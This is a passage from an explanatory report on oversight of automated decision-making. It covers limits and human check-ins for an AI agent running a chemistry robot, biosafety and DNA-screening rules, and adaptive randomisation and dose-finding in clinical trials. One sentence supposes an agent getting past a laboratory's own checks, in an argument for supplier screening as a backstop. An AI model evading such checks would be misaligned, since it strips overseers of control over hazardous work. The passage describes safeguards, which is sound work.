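*Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy based partly on the weaker kind of evidence, typically hundreds of operations without an incident. By the calculation in the previous section, a system that has run 300 operations without an incident could still have an incident rate of about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for pipetting dye, but it is far too high for a reaction that could burst a vessel.

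### When to restart and when to call a person

La Agente Óptima, the agent that ran the five-day flow-chemistry campaign, had less ambitious limits, but a laboratory actually used them. Müller and colleagues described in September 2026 how the agent reached the robot over the internet through a program called RoBridge. RoBridge reads the allowed range and units of each parameter from the robot's own software and refuses anything outside them. It also rejects parameter names it does not recognise, because silently ignoring a misspelled one could produce a different experiment from the one requested.

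Some permissions cannot be given remotely. Before any chemistry begins, a technician has to log in at the robot's own computer and confirm which vial is in which position. RoBridge also will not start a campaign while the machine is under maintenance. These rules exist because the agent cannot verify from a distance what is physically in and around the robot.

RoBridge can restart a campaign by itself after a fault, because many faults, such as a lost connection to a device, disappear when the software reconnects. RoBridge does not restart after an impossible recipe or a programming error, since those would recur. If any fault happens twice in a row, RoBridge stops and waits for a person.

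RoBridge recognises a repeated fault by the type of error and the device involved. It ignores the wording of the error message, which may contain a different time or volume for each error. It also saves its count of repeated faults, so restarting the program does not erase it. The count resets only after a successful run or when a person takes responsibility for the machine.

This is a good rule for faults that stop the equipment, but other mistakes need a different check. The first run of the campaign failed because the spectrometer rejected a timing value of 1.64 seconds. The supervising program queued a second run with the same value, and the agent stopped the campaign and changed the value to 1.6 seconds.

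The actual mistake was that the agent had left the spectrometer on its default setting, which detects hydrogen, although the product's signal came from fluorine. The agent had earlier suggested that this default might be worth confirming, but it was the operator who found the mistake. With the fluorine setting, 1.64 seconds was correct, so the operator told the agent to restore that value. A range check could not have found this error, because the hydrogen setting was valid for other experiments.

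A later pause was more successful. The robot's analysis software marked one run as failed, even though it had calculated a yield of 25.0%. The supervising program kept the figure out of the statistical model and paused the campaign, and the agent asked the operator whether to discard, accept or repeat the run. The operator chose to repeat it under the same conditions, and the yield was 48.5%, the best up to then. Had the program accepted the first figure, the model's data would have shown a very good set of conditions as mediocre.

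### Permission from outside the laboratory

A laboratory's staff can change their own software, as the Toronto researcher did with the budget. Some biological experiments therefore also need permission from people outside the project.

Many universities and institutes have a biosafety committee, which reviews work with modified organisms or dangerous microbes. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has long required such committees at institutions that receive its funding for recombinant DNA research. The committee considers which organisms and genetic changes the researchers plan to use, and what containment the work needs.

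Using an AI agent makes it harder to specify the work in advance. If the committee has approved changes to one gene in one harmless strain, the agent should be permitted to make only those changes, and a request to change another gene should go back to the committee. The software can enforce this if someone has translated the approval into a list. Enforcement is harder when the approval depends on an expected result, such as whether a change might make a microbe more harmful, because that requires a judgement about biology, which a simple list can't replace.

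American rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous have been changing since May 2025, when an executive order required federal agencies to suspend funding for such work until a stricter policy was ready. A campaign in this area should not be able to drift into restricted research through a series of small changes. It is safest to keep anything near that boundary out of the agent's permitted set and have people propose it separately.

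The US government's newest control, announced on 5 November 2026, applies to orders for synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on a report in *Science*, says that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. This was previously voluntary. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so some may not apply until October 2027.

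Supplier screening suits AI-directed research because it works the same way whether a person or an agent designed the sequence. Nobody in the laboratory can edit the supplier's rules, and an agent that gets past the laboratory's own checks still has to obtain the material from the supplier.

The policy applies only to sequences of at least 50 base pairs, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that determined people could still find ways around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to set up much of the system without a matching budget.

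Laboratories without federal money are also exempt. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the federal scheme workable and calls on Congress to extend screening to these laboratories. Esvelt hopes the policy will prompt suppliers to screen every customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell in the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives.

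It is too early to know how well suppliers will screen orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These are goals for 2030, so a laboratory should not assume today that a supplier will catch what its own software misses.

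Screening also checks only the DNA that a laboratory buys, not what the laboratory does with it. As Gronvall noted, researchers can modify DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. If an agent chose such an experiment using material the laboratory already had, no supplier would see an order, and only the biosafety committee and the laboratory's own limits could stop it.

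## How do algorithms choose doses and treatments in clinical trials?

In a clinical trial, an algorithm may set the odds that the next patient receives each treatment, pick the dose for the next few patients, or decide whether to send a message to a participant's phone on a given night. It usually follows a formula that statisticians fixed before the first patient enrolled. These formulas closely resemble those used in self-driving laboratories, but a bad choice in a trial can give a patient the worse treatment or too much of a drug.

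Most trials assign patients to treatments by fixed odds, typically 50:50, whatever the results so far. This keeps the groups comparable, but it can look strange to a doctor who already thinks one treatment is better. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, write that many physicians refuse to take part for this reason. An adaptive trial changes as data arrive, by rules written beforehand. When those rules use the results so far to change a patient's odds of getting each treatment, statisticians call this response-adaptive randomisation.

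### Thompson's rule

In 1933 William Thompson proposed that a patient's chance of receiving a treatment should equal the current probability that it is the better one. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* traces the idea to Thompson's concern about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. The rule, now called Thompson sampling, has become far more common in software than in medicine.

Suppose that 3 of the first 10 patients on treatment A have responded, and 5 of the first 10 on treatment B. The algorithm starts with flat priors, which treat every response rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. These results turn the priors into two broad curves:

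p<sub>A</sub> ~ Beta(4, 8) and p<sub>B</sub> ~ Beta(6, 6)

The first number in each bracket is one plus the number of responders, and the second is one plus the number of non-responders. The curves centre on about 33% and 50%, and they overlap a good deal. The probability that B has the higher response rate is 0.81, so the next patient has an 81% chance of receiving B. A computer can skip calculating this probability by drawing one response rate at random from each curve and assigning the treatment with the higher draw.

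If the next patient receives B and responds, the probability that B is better rises to 86%. If the patient does not respond, it falls to 75%. A single result can therefore move the odds by five or six points at this stage, when the difference between the treatments may still be luck. Thall and Wathen devised a gentler version in 2007, which raises the probabilities to a power c:

chance of receiving B = P<sup>c</sup> / (P<sup>c</sup> + (1 − P)<sup>c</sup>)

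Here P is the probability that B is better. Setting c to 1 gives Thompson's odds of 81:19, setting it to ½ gives 67:33, and setting it to 0 gives 50:50. Alternatively, c can rise during the trial, from almost 0 at the start to ½ at the end. In a trial of 200 patients, the odds for the twenty-first would then be only 52:48.

A rule that always chose the treatment with the better record could keep choosing an inferior option, as could a laboratory rule that uses only the predicted yield. Even if A's first ten patients were just unlucky, no one would receive A again unless B's response rate fell below A's 30%.

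### Twelve newborns in Michigan

Doctors at the University of Michigan tried a related rule in the 1980s on newborns whose lungs were failing. They were testing extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the baby's blood so that the lungs can rest. Earlier results had been promising. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) explain in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* that they felt obliged to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a potentially lifesaving treatment from half the babies.

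The rule works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, which meant a ventilator and drugs. Each baby gets the treatment shown on a ball that is drawn at random and then put back. If the baby survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, it gains a ball for the other one.

The first baby received ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2:1 in favour of ECMO. The second received conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to 3:1. The next eight babies were all assigned to ECMO and survived. By then the urn had gained ten ECMO balls, the limit the team had set in advance, so they stopped randomising. Two more babies received ECMO and also survived. In total, all eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

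Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Ware (1989) explains in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* why few others were so sure. Only one baby had received conventional treatment, and critics pointed out that it was the sickest in the study. Another hospital had reported that 15 babies with a similar condition all survived on a modified form of ventilation. The case for ECMO therefore depended on the Michigan team's belief that at least 80% of such babies would have died without it. The team based that belief on earlier patients, whose data it had not published.

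Such a lopsided trial was fairly likely. If every baby on ECMO survives, the chance that all eight babies after the second will be assigned to ECMO is 27%. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to about 8%. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

The rule also needed quick outcomes. The statisticians updated the odds when a baby died or its lungs recovered, usually within days. Three of the eleven ECMO survivors died later, two from complications of conditions they were born with and one at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during treatment. No rule that updates within days can take account of these later deaths.

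Ware and colleagues then ran a second trial at two Boston hospitals, where 11 of 13 comparable babies had died in 1982 and 1983. They randomly assigned babies to conventional treatment or ECMO with equal probability until four in one group had died. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, as did all nine on ECMO. After the fourth death, every new baby received ECMO, and 19 of these 20 survived.

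Surprisingly, 60% of the conventional group survived, compared with the about 15% expected from the hospitals' own records. The groups were small, but this is a good reason to distrust a trial that relies on past patients for its comparison, as the Michigan trial had to.

Even so, the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) described the value of ECMO for these babies as controversial. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant* (Elbourne, 2002) combined the British trial with three American ones and found that ECMO reduced the risk of death by 56%. The urn in Michigan had therefore favoured the right treatment, but it had produced so little evidence about the alternative that other doctors had to repeat the comparison, and four babies on conventional treatment died during the repeat trial in Boston.

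The episode discouraged many researchers from using the method. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, looked for trials that had planned to use it and found none between 1985 and 2003. They seem to have missed at least one, a 1994 trial of fluoxetine for depression, which began with a period of ordinary randomisation to avoid having too few control patients.

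### Who gains when the odds shift?

Much of the argument since then has been about simulated trials. Thall, Fox and Wathen conclude in *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2015) that response-adaptive randomisation has a high chance of sending many more patients to the worse treatment, makes real differences harder to detect, and exaggerates the differences it finds. Robertson, Lee and colleagues reply in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) that these criticisms apply mainly to Thompson sampling and its gentler versions, which are only some of the available methods.

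Robertson and colleagues simulated a trial with 200 patients in which 25% of patients respond to A and 35% to B.

| How the trial assigns patients | Average number of responders | Chance that A gets over 20 more patients than B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| Gentler version, c = ½ | 64 | 9% |
| Gentler version, c rising from 0 to ½ | 63 | 4% |
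| A method designed to preserve power | 61 | 0.3% |
| Everyone gets B, if people knew it was better | 70 | 0% |

Thompson sampling gains five responders on average, half as many as perfect knowledge would gain. But in about one trial in seven, it gives many more patients the worse treatment than the better one, B, because an unlucky start for B leaves too few patients on it to correct the mistake quickly. Thall and colleagues found the same rate, 14%, in their own simulations, and found that randomising the first 20 patients equally reduced it to about 8%.

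The 7% for a coin toss is due to chance alone, and trials can avoid such imbalances by randomising in small balanced blocks. The risk also depends on the size of the difference between treatments. If 45% of patients respond to B instead of 35%, Thompson sampling is less likely than a coin toss to give many more patients the worse treatment. When the treatments are almost equally good, it does so more often, but the patients lose little by it.

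Power, the chance of detecting a real difference, tends to suffer because a comparison is only as good as its smaller group allows. The variance of the measured difference is

p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n<sub>B</sub>

where n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of patients in each group. In the simulation, Thompson sampling put about 52 patients on A and 148 on B on average. A trial with that split would need about 23% more patients to measure the difference as precisely as one with equal groups. The extra patients would have to come from somewhere, and treatment outside the trial would have to wait for the answer.

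The method in the table that preserves power aims for a particular split, in which the share of patients on B is

√p<sub>B</sub> / (√p<sub>A</sub> + √p<sub>B</sub>)

This split gives the fewest treatment failures for a chosen level of precision. In the example it is only 54:46, so the method gains just one responder.

Another formula, called Neyman allocation, makes the comparison as precise as possible without considering which treatment is better for patients. It assigns more patients to the treatment with more variable results. If 60% of patients respond to A and 90% to B, results on A vary more, so about 62% of patients would receive A. Like a laboratory algorithm that scores experiments only by expected information, Neyman allocation has no term for harm, in this case to the patients on A.

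Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about the methods they have in mind. Thompson sampling helps patients in the trial somewhat but reduces its statistical power, while the methods that preserve power help patients very little. For a final comparison of two treatments, neither approach seems clearly better than assigning patients with equal odds and planning a few points at which the trial can stop early, as Thall and colleagues recommend.

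Their third complaint is that the results exaggerate the benefit, but in the 2014 chapter Thall and colleagues found that most of the exaggeration came from checking for a winner after every patient. A trial that checked as often but assigned treatments with equal odds exaggerated the benefit about as much.

### When the patients or the data change

Response-adaptive randomisation can also mislead when patients change over the course of a trial. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good. The first 100 patients are quite ill, and 30% of them respond. Doctors then start recruiting healthier patients, and 50% of the next 100 respond. If B got lucky early on, the algorithm might split the first 100 patients evenly but assign 20 of the next 100 to A and 80 to B. More of B's patients would then come from the healthier group, which would make B look better than A.

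| | Patients on A | Responders on A | Patients on B | Responders on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Next 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 25 (36%) | 130 | 55 (42%) |

B now appears more than six percentage points better only because more of the healthier patients received it. If each patient had been equally likely to get either treatment throughout the trial, both groups would have had the same mixture of patients.

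Thall and colleagues simulated trials in which response rates rose by 20 percentage points from start to finish. With Thompson sampling, 36% of these trials wrongly found one of two equally good treatments to be better, compared with 18% without the rise. Even 18% is far too high for a serious trial, but these simulations checked for a winner after every patient, which made false positives more likely.

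One remedy is to compare patients only with others who joined at about the same time. In the example, A and B have identical response rates within each hundred, so the false difference disappears. Robertson and colleagues report that such analyses can remove the extra false positives but usually reduce power. They also cite research suggesting that only large changes over time cause serious problems. That is reassuring for a short trial of a stable disease but less so in an epidemic, where the patients, the virus and the standard treatment may all change within months.

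Incorrect data can distort an algorithm's choice of treatments. Thall and colleagues describe a trial that compared two drug treatments for sarcoma, a type of cancer, and adjusted the odds of receiving each treatment separately for four kinds of patients. Doctors and nurses entered patients' details on a website and got many of them wrong, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four groups. The errors made patients more likely to receive the better treatment, which Thall and colleagues put down to "sheer luck".

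When an algorithm uses patient records to set the odds of receiving each treatment, an error in the records can affect the next patient's treatment before anyone finds it. If the odds were fixed, staff could correct the records before the final analysis, and the error wouldn't change anyone's treatment. Thall and colleagues recommend that a second person check any data the algorithm uses to assign treatment.

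### Trials with many treatments

The case for shifting the odds is stronger when a trial has several treatments. If one of five is much better than the rest, equal odds give four in five patients a worse treatment. The algorithm can also move patients away from a poor drug without shrinking the best drug's group. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which a version of Thompson sampling had more power than a standard design that drops failing treatments at planned stages, when only one drug worked. But every new drug is compared with the control group, so an algorithm that assigns too few patients to that group weakens every comparison.

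I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, is the best-known example. It tests several drugs and classifies patients by biomarkers, which are measurable features of their tumours. The algorithm estimates how well each drug works against each type of tumour. If a drug does well against one type and poorly against another, the algorithm becomes more likely to assign it, but only to patients with the first type.

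Drugs also enter and leave the I-SPY 2 trial. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* reports that a drug could "graduate" when its estimated probability of success rose above 85%. A graduating drug was ready for a larger confirmatory trial, so the algorithm's estimate did not by itself determine whether doctors should adopt it. Robertson and colleagues consider adding, graduating and dropping drugs arguably more important to I-SPY 2 than its changing assignment odds.

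REMAP-CAP applied similar methods to pneumonia that patients had caught outside hospital, and its researchers later adapted it for COVID-19. The approach is attractive in a pandemic because there may be many possible treatments, little knowledge and a constant supply of new patients. But the mix of patients also changes quickly in a pandemic, so a trial like this needs to compare people treated at about the same time.

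Researchers usually limit the algorithm's control over who gets which treatment. Wilson and colleagues identified 65 trials that planned to shift the odds of patients being assigned to each treatment. Of these, 88% began with a period of fixed odds and 51% restricted how far the odds could move. Such a restriction might guarantee every treatment at least a 10% chance of being assigned, so that a run of bad luck couldn't remove it from the trial.

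Their results are more encouraging than the simulations of Thompson sampling. None of the trials that reported results gave too many patients an ineffective treatment, and on average these trials used 22% fewer patients than planned. However, more than half did not adequately report how the odds had changed, so an imbalance could be hard for outsiders to spot. Because 85% of the trials also planned other adaptations, such as stopping early, the shifting odds may explain little of the reduction in patients.

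Some statisticians object to the method on principle. Begg called it "explicitly unethical" in 2026, partly because of a view of equipoise, the uncertainty among experts that justifies randomising patients at all. In *Rejoinder* (2026), Baas, Pin and colleagues answer that experts are rarely split evenly, so giving patients unequal odds of receiving each treatment need not be less ethical than giving them equal odds. They and other colleagues began the exchange with *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (2026), where they ask researchers to justify whichever design they choose, including a fixed one. This is sensible because the results depend so much on the formula and the disease.

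The method cannot be used in some diseases because outcomes take too long. If doctors cannot tell whether a treatment has worked until the last patient has joined, the results come too late to guide the choice of treatment for anyone in the trial. In the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, an outcome typically took about 56 days.

### Finding a tolerable dose

Researchers have to find a suitable dose of a new drug before they can compare it with an old one. In cancer trials, they often look for the highest dose patients can tolerate, defined as the dose at which a chosen share of patients suffer a serious side effect. The leukaemia trial described in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* set this share at 33%. A dose-finding algorithm therefore aims for a certain rate of harm, unlike the safe optimisers in the earlier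 pressure example, which try never to exceed a limit. The choice of 33% as an acceptable rate is a medical judgement that the algorithm takes as given.

The traditional procedure, called 3 + 3, treats patients in groups of three and moves the dose up or down depending on how many have serious side effects. It needs no statistical model but does not estimate the right dose very well. The *continual reassessment method* uses the results at every dose to estimate the risk at each one. According to *Adaptive trial designs*, this method gives fewer patients an ineffective dose and is less likely to misjudge the tolerable dose.

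The method starts from doctors' guesses. For the five doses in the leukaemia trial, they guessed that 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50% of patients would have a serious side effect. A common version of the model then makes all five guesses depend on a single unknown number, a:

p<sub>i</sub> = g<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>

Here g<sub>i</sub> is the guess for dose i and p<sub>i</sub> is the revised estimate. If a is 1, the revised estimates equal the guesses. If a is greater than 1, the drug is safer than the doctors thought at every dose, because raising a fraction to a higher power makes it smaller.

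Suppose the prior for a is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that the first three patients take the lowest dose without serious side effects. By Bayes' theorem, the new distribution of a is proportional to the prior times the probability of what happened:

e<sup>−a</sup> × (1 − 0.05<sup>a</sup>)<sup>3</sup>

The average of a is 1.49, and raising each guess to that power gives the third row of the table. If one of the three patients had suffered a serious side effect, the average would have been 0.49, which gives the last row.

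| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily dose (mg per m² of body surface) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Doctors' guess | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% | 50% |
| After no serious side effects in three patients | 1% | 3% | 6% | 19% | 36% |
| After one in three patients | 23% | 32% | 39% | 58% | 71% |

The usual rule gives the next patients the dose whose estimate is closest to the target of 33%. After three results without side effects at the lowest dose, that is dose 5, at 36%, so the rule would multiply the dose by twelve. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* mentions a more cautious alternative, which is to give the highest dose with an estimate below the target. Here that is dose 4, which is still ten times the lowest dose.

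Although three patients at the lowest dose provide very little evidence about the highest one, the model has only one adjustable number, so good results at dose 1 automatically lower its estimate of the risk at dose 5. The calculation is correct, but it relies on the doctors' guesses about how steeply the risk rises with dose. If those guesses are wrong, the next patients could receive a dose that is more dangerous than the model predicts.

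The original method was bolder still, because it gave even the first patient the dose that the doctors' guesses put closest to the target. With these guesses that would be dose 4. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* says that the method was slow to win acceptance because poor initial estimates could expose patients to toxic doses. Researchers responded by adding limits that override the model:

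- The first patients receive the lowest dose.
- The dose may rise only to the next level, so nobody skips an untried dose. In the example, the next three patients would receive dose 2.
- Several patients complete each dose before the model chooses again.
- The dose may not rise immediately after a patient has had a serious side effect.

The table shows why the last limit is needed. After one serious side effect in three patients, dose 2 has the estimate closest to 33%, so the unrestricted rule would raise the dose.

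Newer trials include such limits from the start. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* is the protocol for a trial of a heart drug in people with serious head injuries, for whom a drop in blood pressure could be very harmful. The researchers chose an initial group of three patients, increased the number of groups, and ruled out skipping untried doses. These limits slow the search and may mean that a few more patients receive a dose too low to help them, but they are usually justified when nobody knows how steeply the risk rises.

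None of these limits solves the problem of delayed side effects. Suppose the first three patients seem well, the software updates its estimates, and one of them becomes seriously ill a week later. The software used an estimate of 36% for dose 5 when it should have used 71%. A rule against skipping doses limits the damage, because the next three patients have received dose 2 instead of dose 5. Addressing the error itself requires either a longer wait between groups or a model that gives less weight to patients whom doctors have not yet followed for long.

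### Messages from a toothbrush trial

Doctors can still review each new dose in a dose-finding trial, because the trial involves only a handful of them. In Oralytics, an American trial for people at risk of dental disease, software made thousands of decisions. Each participant received a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that the software would decide before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a message. Some messages gave feedback on earlier brushing or information about dental health, while others offered a chance to win a gift for the participant or a charity.

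The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to a reward. In this case the reward was a measure of brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm as a generalised form of Thompson sampling that takes each person's circumstances into account. For instance, if messages seem to help people who skipped brushing yesterday but not people who brushed well, such an algorithm will send more messages to the first group. It still chooses partly at random for both groups, because it could be wrong about either. HeartSteps, an earlier project, used similar methods to decide when a phone should suggest a walk.

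The main trial began in autumn 2023 with 70 participants, who took part for 70 days each. The algorithm made two decisions a day for each participant, or 9,800 in total. A person could not sensibly approve each one, and would have little basis for calling a particular message on a particular evening a mistake. The researchers instead approved the messages, the reward and the learning rule beforehand, which makes this a clear case of campaign approval with human subjects.

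The designers had to make assumptions about how a message would change people's brushing, because the earlier study had recorded how 32 people brushed over 28 days without sending them any messages. They ran a pilot with ten people first. In the main trial, about five people started every two weeks, so an early fault would have affected only a few of them.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes an automatic system the researchers developed to monitor the algorithm during the trial. Software has to do much of the monitoring because the algorithm runs every day, including weekends.

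Missing data can distort the software's choices. If a toothbrush loses its connection for three days and the software records this as three days without brushing, it would count the last messages as failures, much as the program in the droplet campaign treated failed measurements as bad results. A sensible fallback is to leave the gap empty and choose messages at random, with fixed, known probabilities, until the data return. Researchers can still use those days in their analysis if the software records the probabilities each time.

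A single bad choice in a trial like this results in a useless or irritating message, so there is little reason to restrict individual choices tightly. The reward deserves more scrutiny. If it depends only on the next brushing, it doesn't discourage messages that work tonight but make the person more likely to ignore the app next week. The designers have to add a penalty for that annoyance, and they have to guess how large it should be before they have seen anyone become annoyed.

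## Which decisions must people fix before an adaptive trial begins?

The toothbrush researchers made their main choices before the trial began, and drug regulators expect the same of a company that uses an adaptive trial to show that a treatment works. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry write common guidelines, defines an adaptive design in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on the results so far. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol, the trial's written plan, sets out the possible changes before the trial starts. If a data monitoring committee proposes an amendment after seeing something unexpected, ICH does not count the resulting change as an adaptive design.

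E20 still seems to be a draft in December 2026. ICH endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced it on a web page, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), that carries the label "Not for implementation". At its June 2026 assembly, ICH adopted only an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). After the November assembly, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported that ICH had adopted a guideline on stability testing, and no final E20 seems to have come out since.

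Until one does, older regional guidance stays in force. In the United States, that is the FDA's November 2019 guidance, which rests on much the same principles. Neither text is law. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, by Bretz, Rantell and Koch, explains that the FDA describes its recommendations as non-binding, while European law requires companies to "take into account" such guidelines when they apply to sell a drug.

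### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Suppose companies run 1,000 trials of useless drugs and report an effect whenever chance alone would produce such an extreme result less than 5% of the time. If they analyse each trial's data only once, at the end, they will report an effect that does not exist in about 50 trials.

Suppose each company also looks halfway through and stops if the result passes the same test. About 50 trials stop there. The other 950 continue, and about 33 of them pass at the end, so about 83 trials reach a wrong conclusion instead of 50. The drug will look harmful in about half of these and beneficial in the rest.

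The second look adds fewer than 50 errors because it reuses the first half of the data. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the standardised results from each half, then for a useless drug each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trial declares an effect when

|Z₁| > 1.96 or |Z₁ + Z₂| / √2 > 1.96

The chance of this is 8.3%. More looks raise it further:

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
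|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

One remedy, shown in the last column, is to demand stronger evidence at every look. Another, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, is strictest at the first look and loosens with each one after. With five looks, the threshold rises from about 0.0005% at the first to 4.1% at the last. A trial therefore stops early only for an overwhelming result, and the final test is nearly as easy to pass as usual.

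These thresholds only work if people choose them before the trial begins. A final result that chance would produce 3% of the time counts as a success in a trial with one look but a failure in a trial with five looks and equal thresholds, even if the patients' data are identical. A company that chose the number of looks afterwards could choose a plan that its results had passed.

Other adaptations cause the same problem. ICH warns that changing the number of patients in response to the estimated benefit can more than double the false-positive rate if the company then analyses the data in the ordinary way. A trial that adds patients whenever it narrowly misses statistical significance has another chance to reach it by luck.

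Repeated looks can produce more false positives in a Bayesian trial too. With a flat prior, declaring success once the probability that the drug works passes 97.5% is equivalent to the ordinary test, and would pass about 7% of useless drugs with five looks, against 2.5% with one. A sceptical prior would lower that figure, but regulators would have to agree on how sceptical it should be. Some statisticians deny that the number of looks should matter, because the same data and prior give the same probability however often anyone has looked. ICH accepts Bayesian methods when the reasons for them are clear, but still expects companies to control the chance of a false positive, and says its members have not fully harmonised this part of the draft. The FDA published separate draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026.

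### What goes into the protocol

The six decisions from the start of this report are a convenient way to sort ICH's requirements.

| Decision | What people fix before the first patient | What can wait for results |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Every treatment effect the trial might estimate, and in which patients | Which of the listed effects to pursue |
| Objective | The main outcome and how to analyse it | Nothing |
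| Permitted set | The candidate doses and patient groups; the smallest and largest number of patients | Nothing |
| Pick | The expected rule for choosing among them | The choice itself |
| Stopping rule | The number and timing of looks; the thresholds for success and for giving up | Whether to give up, if the rule is only advisory |
| Power to change | Who analyses the interim results, who recommends and who decides | Unplanned amendments, which fall outside E20 |

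A company also has to justify adapting the trial at all. It has to compare the design with alternatives, including a non-adaptive one, on measures such as the expected number of patients and the chance of detecting a real benefit. ICH wants few, simple adaptations in the late "confirmatory" trials meant to show that a drug works.

It also does not accept an adaptive trial as a substitute for earlier research on dose. Choosing between two doses halfway through is reasonable if a previous trial tested a wide range and left two good candidates. If nobody ran that trial, both doses may be wrong, in which case even a perfect rule for choosing between them can't help. A badly chosen set of permitted interventions in a laboratory has the same weakness, but here a regulator asks to see how the company chose the doses.

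A trial that controls false positives can still overstate a treatment's benefit. Suppose 40% of patients respond to each of two doses, and halfway through, the trial measures each rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The dose that looks better at that point will show an average response rate of about 42.3%, because the company picked the higher number. Early stopping exaggerates benefits in a similar way. ICH generally expects the main estimate to have little or no bias, so it may need to be corrected.

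Stopping early also leaves less information about harm. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 500, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 86% chance of seeing at least one case, while a trial that stops after 300 has only a 45% chance. Because a stopping rule based on benefit doesn't account for this, the people who write the protocol have to set a minimum number of patients and a minimum length of follow-up, however good the early results look.

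### Who may see the results so far

Doctors who learn halfway through a trial that a treatment looks weak may enrol fewer patients, or different ones, and patients may drop out. ICH considers such effects hard to predict and impossible to adjust for, so it recommends that patients, doctors and the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) not know how the treatment groups are doing.

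A separate group of statisticians analyses the interim data and reports to the data monitoring committee. The committee then sends a recommendation, usually without the results behind it, to company staff who are not on the trial team. If the committee recommends stopping the trial, it may share the key results so that the company can decide.

An adaptation can reveal a trial's interim results. Suppose a trial is designed to enroll 400 patients to detect a benefit of 10 percentage points, and the protocol changes that number in inverse proportion to the square of the observed benefit. If the company announces a new target of 625, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the observed benefit so far is 8 points, since 400 × (10/8)² = 625. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sizes, so that many different results lead to the same announcement. The company can also put the details in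 a confidential appendix and tell hospitals only that recruitment continues.

Response-adaptive randomisation is harder to hide because, under Thompson's rule, anyone who learns the odds of assignment knows how likely each treatment is to be the better one. ICH wants the system to change the odds without the sponsor's involvement. To limit the damage from changes in the patients over time, it suggests changing the odds only once or a few times. It also discourages rules that assign each patient without any randomness, because staff might predict the next assignment and choose whom to enrol accordingly. A laboratory optimiser that always runs the highest-scoring experiment is also deterministic, but this is harmless when there are no patients to enrol.

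### The committee beside the algorithm

In a trial with both an algorithm and a committee, the algorithm typically calculates what the adaptation rule implies, and the committee decides whether to recommend it. In an example from ICH, a trial will drop one of two doses halfway through, using a rule based only on benefit. The doses turn out to work about equally well, but the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern, and the rule might still keep it. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that let the committee depart from the rule in such a case, and wants the protocol to describe what might justify a departure. The FDA's 2019 guidance also allows committees to depart from the anticipated algorithm, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*.

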